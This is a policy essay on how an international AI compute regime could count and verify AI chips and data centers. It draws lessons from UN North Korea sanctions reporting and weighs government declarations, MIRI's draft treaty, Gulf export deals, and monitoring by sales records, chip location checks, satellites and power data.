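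Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. This gives Washington another advantage, which the Security Council never had over North Korea. A regime could collect production and sales figures from a few firms instead of waiting for 193 governments to report.

Nvidia has already shown that such a firm can affect a state more than any UN committee has ever affected one that failed to file. In late November 2026 it reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) adds that the company and its partners were still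 working out how to comply with new American controls.

The prospect of tighter controls had already hurt Malaysia. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported that bankers had seen about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers there stop. Governments lost nothing by ignoring the North Korea requests, so lack of interest, the third explanation for missing reports, was plausible there. It is much less plausible for chips, because a government with a reputation for leaking them may lose its data center industry.

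However, the reported halt treated all four countries alike. Singapore and Malaysia have filed reports covering every North Korea resolution and have full export-control laws, and Malaysia also has a permit rule and has made two seizures. Indonesia has no comprehensive law. If strict and lax states lose their supply together, a finance minister could reasonably ask why the country should pay for strict controls. Detailed implementation reports would give Washington and Nvidia grounds to distinguish among the four, so countries would have a self-interested reason to file, which is probably the most reliable kind.

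Relying on American law also ties the regime to American policy, which can change faster than a treaty. In December 2025, two months after Hsu's guilty plea, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Governments asked to stop such chips at their airports might wonder whether they were guarding against a danger or protecting a bargaining position. American rules do little, too, about chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. As China's production grows, a regime built on control of American technology would cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

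### Taiwan

The Security Council can't direct its resolutions to Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Taiwan has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. Only member states owe reports, so Taiwan isn't in any count of states that have never filed one. Taiwan also had two of the world's 100 largest ports in 2020, but Atwood and colleagues left them out and analyzed the other 98.

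If the Council created an AI compute regime in the same form as the sanctions, Taiwan's government, which oversees the main chip factories, would owe no report because Taiwan is not a UN member. It probably couldn't send one voluntarily either. GAO's list includes a report from another non-member, the European Union, but the EU is a recognized UN observer and Taiwan is not. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and could block a Taiwanese report in any committee that decides by consensus. It might also claim the right to report on Taiwan's behalf, although it has no access to the factories' records.

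This would leave the regime without an official count of chips made, which every later figure has to be compared with. Even if all transshipment states reported perfectly, there would be no agreed total to check their entries against.

Taiwan's lack of formal membership need not prevent control of its chip exports. It has its own export-control law and list of strategic goods, and it banned all trade with North Korea in September 2017 although no UN resolution could oblige it to. Its chip makers also depend on American equipment and customers, so US rules are more effective against them than against a trading firm in a distant port. The United States could report the chips that its companies order from Taiwan, which would cover most of the relevant production without a report from Taiwan.

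A treaty outside the UN could include Taiwan more easily than a Council resolution could. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", a category that avoids the question of statehood and would suit a regime about goods crossing borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear material in Taiwan, which is not a member, under an arrangement that involves the United States. China has tolerated that arrangement for decades, but it was already in place when Beijing took over China's seat. A new arrangement for chips would need China to consent, or at least not to object, while Taiwan's chip factories are themselves part of the dispute.

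## Reporting by states that host AI data centers

A state that hosts data centers should find AI chips much easier to count than a transshipment state does. The chips stay in the host state for years, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town, while a transshipment state has a few days at most to notice a crate of them. Finding out who uses the chips is harder, because the customer may be a company on another continent that rents them over the internet, and the only record of its name may be in the operator's accounts.

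### What a host government has to find out

In October 2026 Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced another 84 megawatts of computing capacity with Nvidia chips. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that customer is getting about 25,000 chips. Saudi Arabia could declare the building, its owner and the number of chips without telling other governments who was using more than half of them.

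Remote use of this kind is common. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available through cloud services. Ownership doesn't reliably identify the users either. Epoch AI reports that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US research institute IAPS, distinguishes three things a government might check: where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. Export-control law gives officials power over goods that cross the border. It usually doesn't let them ask who is currently renting chips that an operator has lawfully installed. A country could therefore have a complete export-control law and still be unable to make a useful declaration about its data centers.

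Some governments have part of the authority they would need to report on AI data centers. Since 2024 the EU has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. That threshold is low enough to include a site with several hundred AI chips. But the reports cover energy efficiency and don't identify the customers or what the chips are used for.

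The company that owns the chips may also answer to a different government from the one that hosts them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the activities of firms headquartered in a country and activities on its territory. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but Swiss territory to only one, and Vietnamese companies to one position but Vietnamese territory to four. Neither connection alone gives a government control over an activity. If an American company runs a data center abroad, the host government can inspect the site and the US government can demand the company's records.

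Host governments also have a commercial reason not to ask too much of data center operators. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, which makes speed more important to investors than cheap power or tax breaks. A declaration that takes an operator a week to fill in should matter very little, but having to wait for an inspector's approval could matter a great deal. A country competing for data centers would therefore have a reason to apply an approval rule loosely.

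### What governments would have to declare

The most detailed public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI until it can be done safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the text article by article. They measure chips in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. These are the main declarations:

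| What a government declares | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents: its location, connections, and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days | Other parties, coordinated by a new technical body |
| Any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad | At least 14 days before | The technical body, which must approve it |
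| Any training run above 10²² FLOP, with its code and data | Before it starts | US and Chinese inspectors at the site, who must both approve it |

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a few possible exceptions. It requires declaration starting at 16 H100s because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction.

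This is a much heavier duty than the one-time reports on North Korea. If every UN member joined, the updates alone would come to about 780 filings a year, more than the 1718 Committee received in its first 16 years. A state with no large clusters could repeat the same sentence each quarter, but a state that has them would need a standing office to keep the register. The sanctions record gives little reason to expect governments to create one just because a treaty depends on it.

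Under the draft, inspectors would check declared sites rather than rely on governments' honesty. They would have continuous access and could use cameras, power measurements and reruns of the computing jobs that operators say they have done. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body and approve challenge inspections, which look for undeclared chips. The council's decisions generally require consensus and either country could veto them, so one of the two might be able to block an inspection of its own sites, much as any member can block the 1718 Committee. The draft partly addresses this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services as well.

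Two other proposals from 2025, both summarized in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), give less detail about reports. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues would combine national chip registries, caps on training, and chips that need a renewable license to keep working. According to the same review, these plans depend on tools that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Until such tools exist, the plans would have to rely mostly on declarations and inspectors.

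A weaker version of reporting could start sooner. In MIRI's staged plan, the United States and China would first exchange confidential annual disclosures, including the locations and capacities of data centers. Other countries would then voluntarily report, in a standard format, how many data centers and models they had above agreed sizes. This stage most resembles the sanctions reports, and it would probably have the same gaps, because a country would lose nothing by not taking part.

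### Where the computing power is

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power on every available measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the most recent figures, from October 2026. It used customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. About 72 percent of the computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries had the remaining 18 percent.

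An older method counts known clusters instead of imports. Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of cluster performance and China had 15 percent as of May 2025. That dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, according to the unsigned website *US vs China*, and left out secret government systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) also used Epoch's data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because information about China's computing infrastructure is limited.

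Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. If customs records place some of those chips in the countries they passed through, China's real share is higher than 10 percent and those countries' shares are lower.

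Nobody seems to have published the share of AI data center capacity held by states that never filed a report on North Korea. The United States and China have both filed, which leaves at most 18 percent for the states that haven't. The actual share must be far smaller, because those states are mostly small islands and poorer African countries with few large data centers. It is probably no more than 1 percent, though this is a guess.

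The share in states with weak export-control law is probably larger, because it includes Indonesia and perhaps other fast-growing hosts, but is still likely to be a few percent. Europe, where every state has an export-control law, has less of the remaining 18 percent than its wealth would suggest. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic.

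These shares could change quickly. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the total grows by about a third in the 90 days between updates under MIRI's draft. A report filed only once, like those under the sanctions, would cover a small part of the country's capacity a few years later.

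### The Gulf's agreements with Washington

The Gulf states are the clearest case of countries that became large hosts by agreement with another government. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The companies therefore already had to report on these data centers to the US government, but other governments had no right to see the reports.

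In July 2026, the United States then loosened its rules for the UAE, letting its government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license, according to the Reuters article *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI. The Commerce Department based the change mainly on the alliance, citing decades of work against Iran, help during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

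None of those reasons is about how well the UAE monitors chips, though it may monitor them well. A license application makes the seller state who will receive the chips before they leave, and this change removes that step for some of the largest buyers in the region. The approved companies probably still have to keep records, but an international regime that relied on American licensing files would find less in them about the UAE than before. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, expected the change to speed up AI projects there, which would make the missing applications more important.

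The Gulf also shows how much influence a supplier has. Abu Dhabi's AI campus and Saudi Arabia's data center plans both depend heavily on Nvidia, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, described the company's troubles that November as a threat to both projects. If Washington required the two governments to file a declaration with an international body before they could get more chips, both would very likely file. MIRI's draft would make this a general rule, because countries outside the agreement could expect to be refused AI chips.

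### 8,000 missing chips

An invented example shows how missing declarations would affect the regime's calculations. Suppose chip makers ship 100,000 AI chips in a year and governments have declared 92,000 of them by year's end. The rules require governments to declare every chip, no chips are still in transit, and the makers' figure is correct.

If every state has filed, each government has either listed its chips or stated that it has none. If 8,000 chips are still missing, at least one declaration is wrong, either because a government falsified it or because smugglers moved chips to a place where the authorities didn't find them. Inspectors can compare each declaration with the makers' sales to that country. If the makers sold 20,000 chips to buyers in one country and its government declared 13,000, inspectors can begin there.

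Now suppose that a third of the states, about 64, have filed nothing. The 8,000 chips might be running in ordinary data centers in those countries, whose governments never filled out the form. They might also be in a secret facility in a country that filed. The gap is the same size as before, but it is no longer good evidence that anyone has hidden chips.

Sales records can help show how much of the gap the silent states explain. If the makers sold only 1,000 chips to buyers in those states, direct sales explain at most an eighth of the 8,000-chip gap. But the other 7,000 could have reached the same states through lawful resales that no maker recorded. A smuggler could therefore list a silent state as the destination on the papers, because no declaration from that state would contradict them. A government that had hidden chips could also suggest that they had gone to a silent state.

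A state with no AI data centers could say so in a one-sentence report, or nil return. Such a report would be almost useless to the 1718 Committee, which wants to know about states' laws, but it would help an AI compute regime because each one leaves fewer places where the chips could be. The regime should therefore make nil returns as easy as possible to file, even if it demands much more from large hosts.

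Under MIRI's draft, a government doesn't have to declare a set of 16 H100s or fewer, so 500 separate offices with 16 each could lawfully account for all 8,000 chips in the example. The same chips in one building could pass the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half, and no one could tell from the total alone which arrangement existed.

Real totals would also be less exact. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China spans a range of more than a million H100-equivalents, and the mismatch Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records has several possible explanations. A regime would have to decide how large a gap justified an inspection, and would probably ignore gaps smaller than its counting error.

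### Records that could replace the reports

If governments report so unreliably, a regime might do better to collect its information from companies, chips, satellites and power grids instead. Scher and colleagues rate such methods by the size of cluster each can find, and other researchers have tested or used several of them. The table gives the state of each method in late 2026.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | How mature it is |
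|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' sales records | How many chips went to each first buyer | Later resales, renters and uses | The companies have them; outsiders rely on estimates |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Who uses it and for what | Workable, but no general requirement |
| Satellite images | Large sites, their growth and cooling | Small sites and exact chip counts | In regular use |
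| Power data | Sites with unusually high demand | What the electricity is for | Utilities have it; best for 10,000 chips or more |

Sales records are the best starting point because few companies design AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales for just five: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. These companies could immediately replace the estimates with exact numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips, though mainly for large American companies and for Chinese customers as a group.

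Chips often can't be traced after the first sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. CNAS (2025) therefore urged the US export-control bureau to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. These notices would give the United States something close to a worldwide register of American chips, though its accuracy would depend on resellers in other countries reporting truthfully.

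Tavenner's piece is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who assessed five kinds of location check with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks passed. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may have been busy.

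The CSET researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still favor a ping-based system with a small number of inspections, because someone has to check in person when a chip gives the wrong answer or none. A missing reply is a little like a missing national report in that it can have several causes. The chip could be broken, unplugged or in a country where it shouldn't be.

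As of October 2026, the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks, was still a proposal. Older chips would need new software, which owners could decline to install. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips' security would hold against a determined state, and they think chips that resist covert tampering by a capable government are two to five years away. The bureau that would follow up on the alerts is also short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

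Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a more basic objection, that a chip's location does not show who controls it or what it is used for. A chip in Singapore could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company, or it could be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Given the CSET results, the article goes too far in dismissing location checks as unworkable, but it is right that they resolve only the first of the questions a host government faces.

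Satellite images already work well for monitoring the largest data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses them along with building permits, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI is a small research organization using public information, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But Scher and colleagues rate images as very useful only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and useless at 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centers, which it considers very hard to find.

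Power data can also miss AI chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need at least seven megawatts before cooling. That much demand stands out in many places, but not next to an aluminum smelter, which is why Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to smelters. A hundred chips would be hard to identify from power data because they use no more power than a large shop.

Together these sources could replace much of what governments would report about the number and location of chips, at least for large sites with American chips. For those sites, Nvidia's invoices and satellite images are probably better evidence than government reports.

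### What only a government can do

None of these sources shows who is renting a chip or what that customer is training. The operator knows who the customer is and may know something about the training, but it has commercial reasons to keep both private. Getting this information requires the legal power to make operators register, open their customer records, admit inspectors and switch machines off, and to penalize those that refuse. Normally, only the host government can give an inspector the right to enter a building on its territory.

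Even the United States would need new law. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed an act in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They suggest that moving privately owned chips into monitored sites might require the government to use its power to take property for public use, with compensation. A country with a small legal service would find such a law at least as difficult to write as an export-control act for dual-use goods, which most UN members don't have.

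Concentrated ownership offers a partial way around the problem. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, so one US law could require them to declare their chips in every country where they operate. Host countries' laws might forbid them to hand over some customer records, and their declarations would leave out the other 29 percent. Even so, they would add more to the regime's total than first reports from all 62 states that have never filed.

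### One refusal or sixty missing reports

The same concentration supports a stronger objection, that the regime should focus on the United States and China and ignore small states. Measured by computing power, this is mostly right. If the United States refused to declare, the regime would have no declarations for about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, and would probably lose access to Nvidia's sales records too. Satellites and foreign reports could not make up for that.

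A Chinese refusal to report would damage the count less, but it would still be worse than silence from the states that never file. Outsiders can estimate the capacity of China's largest sites. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so the chip makers' records do not yet miss much by leaving out Chinese chips. But an estimate of a building's capacity doesn't show what its owners are training, and American officials would be unlikely to accept limits on their own companies while China kept that secret.

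Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. The North Korea record is a reason for caution, because both countries voted for every sanctions resolution and almost a third of the other UN members still sent no reports. Control over the supply of chips would give the two countries much more influence in an AI compute regime, but only over governments that want chips.

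Another problem with the objection is that a country with a tiny share of the world's AI compute could still pose a danger. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that was 10 to 15 percent of the world total, the total was between 13 and 20 million. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then hold less than a tenth of one percent, too little to affect any national ranking, yet in a little over a day it could pass the level of training that MIRI would ban. A company that wanted to avoid its own government's rules could rent or build such a site in a country that declares nothing.

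The sixty therefore matter more the smaller the training runs the regime tries to stop. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times higher than MIRI's, the same site would need about four months to reach the limit, and satellite images or power data would have a fair chance of exposing the site first. At MIRI's limit, an inspector who had to wait for a reply from a ministry that has never answered the Security Council would arrive long after the training had finished.
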